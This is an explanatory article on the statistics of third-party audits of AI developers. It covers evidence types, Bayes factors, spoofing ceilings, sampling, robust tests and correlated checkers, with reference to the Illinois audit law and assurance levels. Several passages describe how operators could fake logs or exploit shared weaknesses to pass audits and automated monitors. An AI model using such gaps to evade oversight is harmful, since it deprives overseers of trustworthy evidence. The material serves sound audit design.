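# Limits of third-party audit evidence when observations can be spoofed

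## Auditors, evidence and faked records

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, somebody outside the company checks whether a claim the company makes about its systems or conduct is true. The outside party is the auditor, which much of the technical literature calls the verifier. The party making the claim is the operator, or prover, and may be an AI developer or the owner of a data centre. An operator whose claim is false is a violator, whether or not it knows the claim is false.

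The auditor never sees everything that happened, only a finite set of files, readings and test results, most of which the operator handles first. If the operator may have faked some of them, the auditor has to decide how much confidence the rest can justify.

### Two claims

Compute means both computing power and the amount of calculation done with it. The amount is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. A training run is the long calculation in which a developer repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters to fit a body of data. A checkpoint is a copy of those parameters saved at one moment of the run. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without a pause, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 operations, a total that matters in law, as explained below.

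An operator might claim that a data centre performed no more than X operations over a stated period. Because this claim is about a total, one undeclared job on a machine the auditor doesn't know about can make it false, even if the rest of the accounts are accurate.

A developer makes a training claim when it gives the auditor a model and a description of a training run (data, code, settings and a series of checkpoints) and says that the run produced the model. The claim is about the history of an object the auditor can examine. It is false if the declared run would have produced a different model, or if the developer trained the model further on material it left out of the description.

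Many properties of a frontier model are hard to verify, even for its own developer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, counts the amount and allocation of compute and the provenance of training data among the easier ones, which could be verified "today or in the near future". That phrase does not separate what can be verified now from what may become verifiable soon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists the verification of compute workloads, training data and the training process as open problems.

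### What reaches the auditor

The weakest evidence an auditor can receive is a signed statement that the data centre stayed under a limit X. Anyone authorised to speak for the operator can sign a false one without any technical work, and only the penalty for lying deters them.

A record is something the operator's systems or staff wrote down, such as job logs, an inventory of chips, or the list of checkpoints from a run. The operator can invent or edit it, and so can an employee or intruder with access to the files, without management knowing. A log takes more work to fake than a letter because it has to agree with the other logs, though the operator may well control those too.

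A measurement is a reading of a physical quantity, such as the electric power a building draws. If the auditor owns and seals the meter, the operator cannot simply type in a different number, and the people who could fake the reading are those who built, installed or serviced the meter or who control the line that carries its data. If the operator reads its own meter and emails the figures, the auditor has a record rather than a measurement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that even tamper-detecting power meters cannot show what the chips were computing.

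Auditors produce test results themselves, for example by putting questions to a model or by re-execution, which means rerunning a sampled part of a declared computation and comparing the results. The operator does not write the answer, but it usually supplies what is tested, so it could present a model other than the one it deploys or prepare for questions it had seen in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how such audits should work, therefore calls for test environments in which the company can neither observe nor influence the tests. An auditor could also fake its own results, which is a concern for anyone relying on the audit and one reason the proposal sets rules on who pays the auditor.

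### Prior odds, Bayes factor, posterior odds

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The Bayes factor, B, connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × B

B = (probability of the evidence if the claim is true) ÷ (probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

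Suppose an auditor gives the compute claim a prior probability of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The auditor applies a check that an honest operator always passes and a violator passes one time in ten, and the operator passes. B is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, so the posterior odds are 10 to 1 and the probability that the claim is true is 10/11, about 91%. The remaining 9% is the probability that the operator is a violator who passed the check. An auditor who started at 10% would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by the same factor and end at 10 to 9, about 53%.

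An auditor can estimate one part of B, how often honest operators pass, by trying the check on a few cooperative ones. The other part, the "one time in ten", is harder to estimate because it is a judgement about somebody who may study the check before deciding what to do. The auditor's doubt about that number limits how large B can be.

### Errors, omissions and spoofs

Honest error is the mildest way for evidence to mislead. For example, a scheduler fails to log the jobs that crashed, or somebody adds up the wrong column. These mistakes aren't designed to get past the auditor, so ordinary sampling has a fair chance of finding them. They also sometimes cause operators whose claims are true to fail. If honest operators passed the check above only 80% of the time, B for a pass would drop from 10 to 8.

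In selective disclosure, a developer gives the auditor genuine documents but withholds others. Brundage and colleagues describe a version they call portfolio blindness, in which the auditor examines a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere. The finding is correct for the audited system and misleads only if someone reads it as a finding about the company. Checking whether the logs are authentic has a Bayes factor of 1 against this problem, because genuine logs pass whether or not other logs exist. This is a serious gap for the compute claim, because that claim is about a total.

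Spoofing means making a false claim produce the observations a true one would. It directly raises the denominator of B, the violator's chance of passing. As the violator's records come to resemble honest ones, that chance approaches the honest operator's, and when the two are equal, a pass is no evidence of compliance. Brundage and colleagues similarly distinguish error from fraud, noting that lighter audits may catch unintentional misstatements but are less likely to catch intentional deception.

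### Who now has to have an audit

These distinctions now matter in practice in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315, now Public Act 104-0538) in July 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds nothing comparable in California or New York law. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the Act, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first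 violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework and meets the Act's disclosure duties. Under the engrossed text of the bill, the version before final passage, the auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and insist on review at its own premises. The developer pays the auditor but may not tie payment to the result. The clause refers to generally accepted auditing standards and does not mention the auditor taking its own measurements or running its own tests. An auditor who used only these materials would work mostly from statements and records.

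The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Whether a developer falls under the Act therefore depends on how much computing it did and on which runs led to the model.

It is less clear who will do the work. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in a newspaper column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. California has started by regulating auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two September 2026 laws that regulate who may conduct AI audits and make registration compulsory from 2029, but do not require developers to have an audit. An executive order nine days later moved some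 of the deadlines forward by about a year.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its third layer of control is an external auditor or evaluator, who is to make "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). CBS News calls it a voluntary, nonbinding pledge (*With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their earlier promises, made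 in 2023, based on what they had publicly disclosed, and the average was 52%.

### How much outsiders can check today

Without an audit, an outsider has only what developers publish. In *From Claim to Check* (2026), Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators and assessed whether a reader could validate each one using only the material released with it. A reader could do so for about 13 claims (21%). The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and missing access to the context of the evaluation. The study is a small proof of concept that uses Chaudhury's own rubric, and a claim that nobody can check may still be true. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule used a larger sample and a different scale, and found that only 38.1% of 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports were well supported, with a lower share of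 26.3% for safety claims.

Non-public access is the obvious remedy, and Brundage and colleagues sort it into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor works from | What it still assumes or cannot detect | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks of access through the model's programming interface, some internal information, company statements | Takes company statements largely at face value; misses any intentional concealment | Achievable now |
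| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Assumes the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving; misses undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to models, training data and detailed logs | Assumes the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent; misses compromised monitoring or hardware, and collusion among several parties | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
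| AAL-4, very high | Checks built into hardware, unannounced inspections, several audit teams with no shared dependencies | Misses wholly novel evasion techniques and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The proposal estimates costs of $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, rising to several million dollars a year at the top two levels, but labels these figures very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither level can detect an undisclosed training run, so neither can do much to verify a compute claim if the operator is prepared to lie. AAL-3 can detect major undisclosed runs, but only with adequate compute accounting, which compares the computation declared and checked with what the known chips could have done.

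Brundage and colleagues write that a "very skeptical party", somebody who believes the company would exploit any opportunity to cut corners or deceive its auditors, would not rely on AAL-3 in very high-stakes situations. The gaps left at AAL-3 are mainly such opportunities, along with weaknesses common to the whole industry. For this sceptic, a violator's chance of passing is roughly the chance that a usable opening exists and that the violator finds it. If she puts that chance at one in twenty and starts from even odds that the company's claim is true, a pass raises the odds to 20 to 1, which leaves nearly a 5% probability that the claim is false. That may be low enough for a purchasing decision, but for cases like verifying US–China cooperation on AI safety standards, Brundage and colleagues want AAL-4, which they judged infeasible when they wrote.

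## How far one audit can move a belief

The sceptic's odds of 20 to 1 came from a check that could only pass or fail. A real audit yields far more information. It may include months of job logs, power readings and checkpoints, and an auditor might expect so much consistent detail to move her odds well past 20 to 1. The length of the record, the chance that a violator could have faked all of it, and the share of it she checked each put a ceiling on B, though the ceiling from length is usually too high to matter.

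### The length of the record

A record of k bits is one of 2^k possible strings. Imagine a violator who can only pick a string at random, so that each string has a probability of 2^-k. For any record r:

probability of r if the claim is true ≤ 1

probability of r if the claim is false = 2^-k

B ≤ 1 ÷ 2^-k = 2^k

B reaches this ceiling only if honest operators always produce the same string. If they produce each of M strings equally often, B is 2^k/M for each one.

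With k = 20 bits, the ceiling is 1,048,576, which is enough to turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against a claim into odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. Twenty bits is less than three letters of plain text, and a kilobyte of logs would raise the ceiling to about 10^2408. File size alone is therefore unlikely to limit an auditor's evidence. The ceiling is so high because random guessing is a poor way to fake a record, and a violator with any skill will do better.

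Forensic scientists know this problem from DNA evidence, where they call B the likelihood ratio. Ratios around 10^20 are common in reported cases, according to *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, and a ratio that size needs only about 66 bits. Britain's Forensic Science Service once quoted no ratio above one billion, because researchers had not adequately tested the independence assumptions behind larger figures. Laboratory mistakes can limit the ratio much more. If a laboratory wrongly reported a match in one of every 1,000 comparisons between different people, the likelihood ratio for a reported match could not exceed 1,000, however many genetic markers agreed. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken make the general point in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* that even a small false-positive probability can matter a great deal.

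### The chance of a complete fake

In an audit, successful spoofing does the same damage as the laboratory's false positives. Let P be the distribution of complete records that honest operators produce, meaning the probability of each possible record. Let c be the full-spoof probability, the auditor's probability that a violator can reproduce the whole of P. A violator who can't do this produces records with some other distribution, G. Averaging over the two cases gives the violator's distribution, Q:

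Q(r) = c × P(r) + (1 − c) × G(r)

The last term cannot be negative, so Q(r) is at least c × P(r), and

B = P(r) ÷ Q(r) ≤ 1/c

This holds for every record, and k does not appear in it. For an auditor with prior probability p, Bayes' rule then gives

posterior probability ≤ p ÷ (p + (1 − p)c)

If c = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 ÷ 0.525, or 95.2%, which is odds of 20 to 1. The sceptic's 20 to 1 was therefore the highest she could have reached from any record while she kept her one-in-twenty estimate.

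The two ceilings can be combined. Suppose honest operators always produce the same k-bit string, and a violator produces a complete fake with probability c and otherwise guesses at random. B for that string is then 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)2^-k). With c = 0.05 and k = 20, B is 19.9996, and more bits could never raise it above 20.

A longer record can still help if it is harder to fake, because that lowers c. Faking logs that must match an electricity supplier's own bills probably takes a more capable violator than faking logs alone. Adding pages from a log generator that the violator already controls does not change c.

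The auditor also has to estimate c for violators, not for all operators. An operator that knows it can fake the records has less reason to comply, so the ability is probably more common among violators than among operators overall. The formula also assumes that every violator who can fake the records does so. If some don't, the auditor can use a lower value for c.

### The share that the auditor checks

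An auditor rarely has time to check every item she receives. Say a developer hands over 1,000 logged segments of a training run, 10 of them false, and she checks 100 chosen at random without ever making a mistake. The first segment she draws is genuine with probability 990/1,000. If it is, 989 of the remaining 999 are genuine, so the second is genuine with probability 989/999, and so on through 100 draws:

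q = 990/1,000 × 989/999 × … × 891/901 ≈ 0.347

More generally, with N items, f of them false and n checked, the chance of missing every false item is

q = C(N − f, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The numerator counts the samples that contain no false item, and the denominator counts all the samples. An honest operator always passes here, so B = 1/q, or about 2.9. An auditor who began at 50% ends at 74%, even though she made no errors and nobody faked a reading. She would have to check 258 segments to bring q down to 5%. If only one segment were false, her sample of 100 would miss it nine times in ten.

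Spoofing lowers these figures further. If a violator also has a 5% chance of producing a fake that would pass any check, B for the 100-segment sample falls from 2.9 to 2.6, and checking all 1,000 segments would raise it only to 20. The formula also assumes that every false item is on the list. Undeclared jobs are missing from it, so sampling has a B of 1 against them, as does authenticating the logs.

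If unsafe behaviour appears on a fraction ε of test inputs, m independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. For a behaviour that appears on one input in 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this probability to derive a lower bound on the error in any estimate of how risky the model will be in use. Let δ be the share of real-world inputs that trigger the behaviour and L the extra harm on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the worst-case model, the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. The proof concerns a model that is indistinguishable from a safe one on all other inputs, and it does not estimate how often such models occur.

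The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates the same kind of probability for nuclear inspections. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) defines detection probability as the chance of finding at least one defective item if somebody has diverted one "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough for a bomb. The agency sets sample sizes with an approximate formula. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* finds that these sizes differ from the exact ones by at most three items in every case relevant to safeguards.

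Choosing f, the number of false items to plan for, is the harder part. Nuclear inspectors derive it from a physical quantity and repeat the calculation for a range of scenarios, from a few grossly defective items to many defective ones. An AI auditor would need an equivalent quantity, such as the smallest amount of undeclared training that matters, before working out how many segments to check.

### Trust after a pass

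Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply the sampling formula to documents written by AI systems, where a reviewer can check only some of the claims. Their measure of trust is the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP), the probability that a document is reliable given that it passed:

PVP = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)

This is the posterior bound above with c replaced by q, the chance that the sample misses every false claim. Bańka and Chudziak add that if accepting a reliable document gains V and accepting an unreliable one loses L (a different L from Srivastava's), the reviewer should accept only when PVP is at least L/(V + L). If L is nine times V, the threshold is 90%.

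The main result is that longer documents pass more easily, but passing is weaker evidence that they are reliable. The test documents were built from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by text and tables. In one series, each unreliable document had two false claims and the reviewer checked five claims. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the share of unreliable ones that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The probability that a document that passed was reliable (PVP) fell from 0.820 to 0.532, barely better than the 50% prior. From the same prior, a PVP of 0.9 requires checking 7 claims out of 10, but 53 out of 80. When the number of false claims grew with the document, at one in five, PVP fell only from 0.819 to 0.761.

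The experiment's result was almost guaranteed, because the labels served as a perfect checker and the reviewer sampled at random, as the formula assumes. It confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how well human or automatic checkers would do. The arithmetic matters for audits because a developer who hands over more genuine logs makes a fixed-size sample less informative, even without intending to bury anything. Assuming random sampling is also optimistic when the operator can guess which items the auditor will choose, unless the operator had to commit to its records beforehand.

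### False alarms and misses

An auditor who has to accept or reject a claim can make two mistakes. A false alarm is the rejection of a true claim, and a miss is the acceptance of a false one. How low she can keep both depends on how far apart the honest and violating distributions are. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

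TV(P, Q) = the maximum, over all events A, of |P(A) − Q(A)|

The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of audit records is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same record. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm and miss probabilities is 1 − TV, as Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) recall in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. At even prior odds, the lowest possible overall error rate is half that minimum sum.

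Spoofing brings the distributions closer together. Let A now be the set of records the auditor accepts. Because Q(r) is at least c × P(r) for every record,

false alarm = 1 − P(A)

miss = Q(A) ≥ c × P(A)

false alarm + miss ≥ 1 − (1 − c)P(A) ≥ c

The last step uses the fact that P(A) cannot exceed 1. In terms of distance, TV is at most 1 − c.

With c = 0.05, the two error probabilities must add up to at least 5%, but the auditor cannot divide that 5% between them as she likes. If she accepts every honest operator, she misses at least 5% of violators. To reduce misses to 1%, she must accept no more than 20% of honest operators, since 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. She would then reject four true claims in five to catch four more violators in every hundred. No developer would tolerate that for long, so tightening the pass mark is a poor answer to spoofing.

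### Huber's cap on a single reading

The standard statistical test multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the observations, so a single bad observation can outweigh the rest if its ratio is near zero or infinity. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, proposed replacing any ratio outside a fixed range with the nearest limit of that range before multiplying.

Suppose an audit takes ten readings from a data centre. Nine have a ratio of 1/2, mildly against the operator, and one has a ratio of 1,000,000 in the operator's favour. Without a cap, the product is about 1,950, which strongly supports the operator's claim, but only because of the one reading. If each ratio is capped at 19, the product falls to 19/512, which favours a violation by about 27 to 1.

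The cap of 19 comes from one of Huber's models, in which each observation has a probability ε of coming from an unknown source. Huber showed that the capped test is the best one for the pair of distributions within that tolerance that are hardest to tell apart. Vallinayagam and colleagues give the equations for the caps. When uncontaminated readings from honest and violating operators never overlap, the upper cap is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 for ε = 0.05. It is 19 rather than 20 because Huber's model allows honest operators' readings to be contaminated too.

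Huber's cap applies to each reading separately, and his model treats the faults as independent, so ten favourable readings could still multiply to 19^10. The ceiling of 1/c is much stricter because it applies once to the whole record, assuming that the same capability may have faked every reading in it. Huber's test protects an auditor against a few bad sensors, but not against a spoofer who controls all of them.

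*Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) makes the capped test more practical by extending it to claims that cover many possible distributions and including a version that keeps its stated false-alarm rate even if the auditor looks at the results as they arrive.

### Two worlds with the same records

If c = 1, every violator can produce honest records perfectly. Then Q = P, B = 1 and TV = 0, and the auditor learns nothing about the claim. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) works through this case for software agents whose owners want to update them. In its example, a hospital tests a rule that gives on-call clinicians temporary permission to export data. The permissions expire before the next shift in one version, while in the other a separate program keeps some of them active and later causes harm. Neither configuration appears in the records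 available before the update, so the reviewer sees identical files in both versions.

Under the theorem, the reviewer may approve, reject or abstain, and may choose at random. Since the files are the same in both worlds, the probabilities of the three decisions are the same too. If the reviewer abstains with probability r, the probabilities of approval and rejection add up to 1 − r, so at least one of them is (1 − r)/2 or more. Approval is wrong in the harmful world and rejection is wrong in the safe one, so a reviewer who abstains 20% of the time will be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the two worlds. Better analysis of the files cannot lower this bound, and the reviewer can avoid error in both worlds only by always abstaining.

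Behera and Payal describe the theorem as an application of standard arguments. They add a test bed of 272 matched pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful. Each of nine decision rules gave the same answer for both members of every pair. The construction guaranteed this, so the result is not evidence of how often real audits face such pairs.

The second experiment gave a monitor fresh reports of whether harm had occurred after the update. The monitor had approved none of the safe deployments after 1,000 reports and 62.5% of them after 2,500. After 5,000, it had classified every safe and harmful deployment correctly. But it met the reliability standard within 20,000 reports in only four of 18 harder conditions, which had rarer groups, smaller differences in harm or missing reports. It also assumes that missing reports are unrelated to harm, which an auditor could not rely on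 if the operator decided which outcomes to report.

### Passing and failing

A failed check can be strong evidence even when a pass is weak evidence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) describes a checker by β, the probability that it accepts something correct, and α, the probability that it accepts something wrong. The Bayes factor for correctness is β/α after a pass and (1 − β)/(1 − α) after a failure.

Suppose honest operators pass an audit 99.9% of the time and violators pass 60% of the time. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that an operator is honest, a pass multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1.7 and raises that probability to 62%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.001/0.4, or 1/400, and lowers the probability to about 0.25%. A failure is therefore much stronger evidence of a violation than a pass is of compliance.

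Spoofing widens the difference between how far a pass and a failure can move a belief. At c = 0.5, a pass supports the claim by a factor of at most 2. If honest operators fail only once in 1,000 checks, and every violator who can't spoof the records fails, a failure counts against the claim by a factor of about 500. A violator who can fake the records perfectly fails no more often than an honest operator, so most violators who fail are ones who couldn't fake them.

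The strength of a failure as evidence depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which is the easier part of B to estimate. If honest operators failed 5% of the time, the failure in the first example would shift the odds by a factor of only 8. An honest operator might fail because a logger crashed or because an intruder edited genuine records to embarrass the company. Before treating a failure as proof, the auditor should ask the operator to explain it and investigate the explanation, especially if she has run the check on only a few honest operators.

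### Choosing a value for c

There is an obvious objection to the 1/c ceiling. Nobody has measured c, so the auditor can reach whatever conclusion she wants by choosing it. A successful spoof leaves no trace in the audit results, and the number of past failures therefore cannot settle the matter either. The objection is right that c is a judgement, but the auditor does not have to settle on one value. She can work out the ceiling for the whole range that reasonable people might defend:

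| c | Largest possible B | Highest posterior from a 10% prior | From a 50% prior | From a 90% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 18.2% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 35.7% | 83.3% | 97.8% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 52.6% | 90.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 69.0% | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 91.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Whether a disagreement about c matters depends on how much confidence the decision requires. From an even prior, two experts who put c at 0.02 and 0.2 get ceilings of 98.0% and 83.3%. Both are high enough for a decision that requires 80% confidence. If it requires 95%, c has to be below about 0.053, so the experts need to resolve whether it is. If it requires 99%, c can be no more than about 0.01. An auditor who works mostly from the developer's own files, as one under the Illinois law might, would have trouble defending a figure that low.

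An auditor who can't decide between two values of c should average them, not the ceilings they imply. If she gives equal weight to 0.001 and 0.2, her c is about 0.1 and her largest B is about 10. Averaging the two ceilings would give about 500, which is fifty times too high. A serious possibility that faking is easy therefore keeps the largest B low, even if a colleague is confident that faking is nearly impossible.

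It is also safer to overestimate ε than to underestimate it. Vallinayagam and colleagues find that a slight overestimate in tests like Huber's can greatly increase the number of observations an auditor needs. A slight underestimate can be worse. For some pairs of distributions, it makes the false-alarm and miss probabilities add up to nearly 1 as observations accumulate, which is no better than tossing a coin. They proved this with specially chosen distributions, so it need not happen in an ordinary audit, but an auditor who chose ε for convenience would have no warning if it did.

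## Why more observations can stop helping

An auditor who can't settle on a value for c may run more checks instead. Even if each check catches most violators, whether a series of passes outweighs her doubts about any one pass depends on how a violator who got past the first check gets past the second.

In independent faking, the violator has to beat each check separately. If it succeeds with probability r each time, it passes n checks with probability r^n, which falls quickly as n grows. In common-cause faking, one capability or breach defeats several checks together. For example, if job logs, a chip inventory and a power report all come from the same database, one breach of that database is enough to fake all three.

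A simple model combines the two. With probability c the violator can fake everything, and otherwise it passes each check independently with probability r. If honest operators always pass, then after n passes

probability of n passes if the claim is false = c + (1 − c)r^n

B = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)r^n)

The table uses c = 0.05 and r = 0.3. The column for independent faking sets c to zero.

| Passes in a row (n) | B, common-cause faking | B, independent faking | Full spoofers among the violators still passing |
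|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 37% |
| 3 | 13.2 | 37.0 | 66% |
| 5 | 19.1 | 412 | 96% |
| 10 | 20.0 | about 169,000 | 99.99% |
| Limit | 20 | none | 100% |

The limit of 20 is again the 1/c ceiling on B. The auditor's first five checks bring B most of the way to that limit, and the next five add less than 1. If she assumed the checks were independent, she would think the second five had multiplied B by 412.

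Knowing each check's error rate would not protect the auditor from this mistake. In this model, violators pass any single check 33.5% of the time, because full spoofers raise the rate above 30%. An auditor who measured that rate perfectly and raised it to the fifth power to calculate B would still get 237.

The last column explains the slowdown. The first check removes mostly unskilled violators, so full spoofers make up a larger share of the group facing the second. By the sixth, almost all the remaining violators are full spoofers. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) describes this survivorship effect in software that releases an AI system's answer only after several automatic checkers accept it. Some wrong answers fall into a blind spot and always pass. Their share of all wrong answers sets a "blind-spot ceiling", which is the same as the 1/c limit.

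Han also works through a milder case, in which some wrong answers are much more likely to pass than others, but none is certain to. The average pass rate is 0.3, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. Starting from an even prior, five passes raise the probability that the answer is right to 95.3%, compared with 99.8% if the checks were independent. The chance of error is therefore about 20 times what it would be with independent checks, and after ten passes it is about 3,000 times as high. More checks keep helping, but slowly. Doubling their number eventually divides the remaining error by about three, while a single extra independent check would reduce it by about as much.

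The posterior from an even prior can never pass 95.2% in the table above, even though the correlation between two checks is only about 0.10, lower than Han's 0.3. Average correlation is therefore a poor guide to the ceiling, which depends on how many violators are almost certain to pass. That number is hard to measure. A violator who passes 97% of checks has a better than even chance of passing 20 in a row, so 20 checks could easily fail to distinguish that violator from one who always passes. Han adds that the estimate has to come from errors the system really makes, since a checker that is good at catching other people's examples may still miss those errors. An auditor would therefore need a collection of false claims by capable violators, and is unlikely to have one. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

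### How much checkers overlap in practice

Using checkers from different suppliers does not make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 human annotators. Individually, the models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

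Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. For n judges with an average error correlation of γ, the formula is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)γ). At the measured correlation of 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/γ. Aksu notes that at a correlation of 0.1, even a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In Kohli's main estimate, the fact that some sentence pairs are harder for every judge explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall.

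*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem with ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Together, the ten models were worth only about 3.5 independent judges when comparing pairs of AI responses, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove their shared errors. In a simulation in *VStress* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote of five checks was 11 percentage points more accurate than a single check when the checks' errors were independent, but no more accurate when the errors were fully shared.

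These results apply most directly to an auditor who uses several AI models to read logs. The errors also occurred without an attacker, so someone who set out to exploit a shared weakness would presumably do more damage than the averages indicate.

### When a perfect record counts against a claim

Honest operators sometimes fail too. Suppose they pass each check 95% of the time, while a full spoofer always passes. With the same c and r as before, B for n passes in a row is

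B = 0.95^n ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^n)

The first 0.95 is the honest pass rate and the second is 1 − c. The denominator settles near 0.05 after about five checks, but the numerator keeps falling because an honest operator becomes less likely to pass every check as the number of checks grows.

| Passes in a row (n) | B if full spoofers never fail | B if full spoofers fail as often as honest operators |
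|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| 10 | 12.0 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20.0 |
| 59 | 0.97 | 20.0 |

In the middle column, B peaks at five passes and has halved by the twentieth. At 59 passes it drops below 1, and the perfect record becomes evidence that the claim is false, because an honest operator would have failed about three times by then.

This decline deserves little weight, because the model assumes that a forger would not think to include some ordinary faults. In the same model, one failure in 20 checks would give a B of about 240 million in the operator's favour, since a full spoofer never fails and other violators almost never pass 19 out of 20. That number depends entirely on the assumption, and no auditor should believe it. The right-hand column drops the assumption, and the decline disappears while the limit of 20 remains.

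The decline also depends on how often honest operators fail. If they pass 99% of the time instead of 95%, B is still 16.4 after 20 perfect checks. An unusually clean record is a good reason to look for a shared cause but a weak basis for an accusation, especially if the operator may have better equipment than the operators the auditor used to set the baseline.

### Pots, witnesses and prime numbers

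*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern in cases where nobody needs to be cheating. Its examples all contain a hidden failure state, a rare condition in which the test stops distinguishing between the two hypotheses.

The first concerns a Roman pot dug up in Britain, which is equally likely to have been made in Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots, half of them British, come from workshops that added the element during manufacture, and those test positive 90% of the time. Five positive results in a row raise the probability of British origin to about 95%. After 20, it falls to about 62%, because the pot has probably come from one of the unusual workshops. With more positive results it approaches 50%, because the pots from those workshops are evenly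 split between British and Italian. In an audit, by contrast, only violators have a false claim to hide, so B can fall below 1.

The second example is a police identity parade. Based on experiments with staged crimes, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased parade, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description, witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of parades are biased and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%, and it starts to fall after the third witness. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

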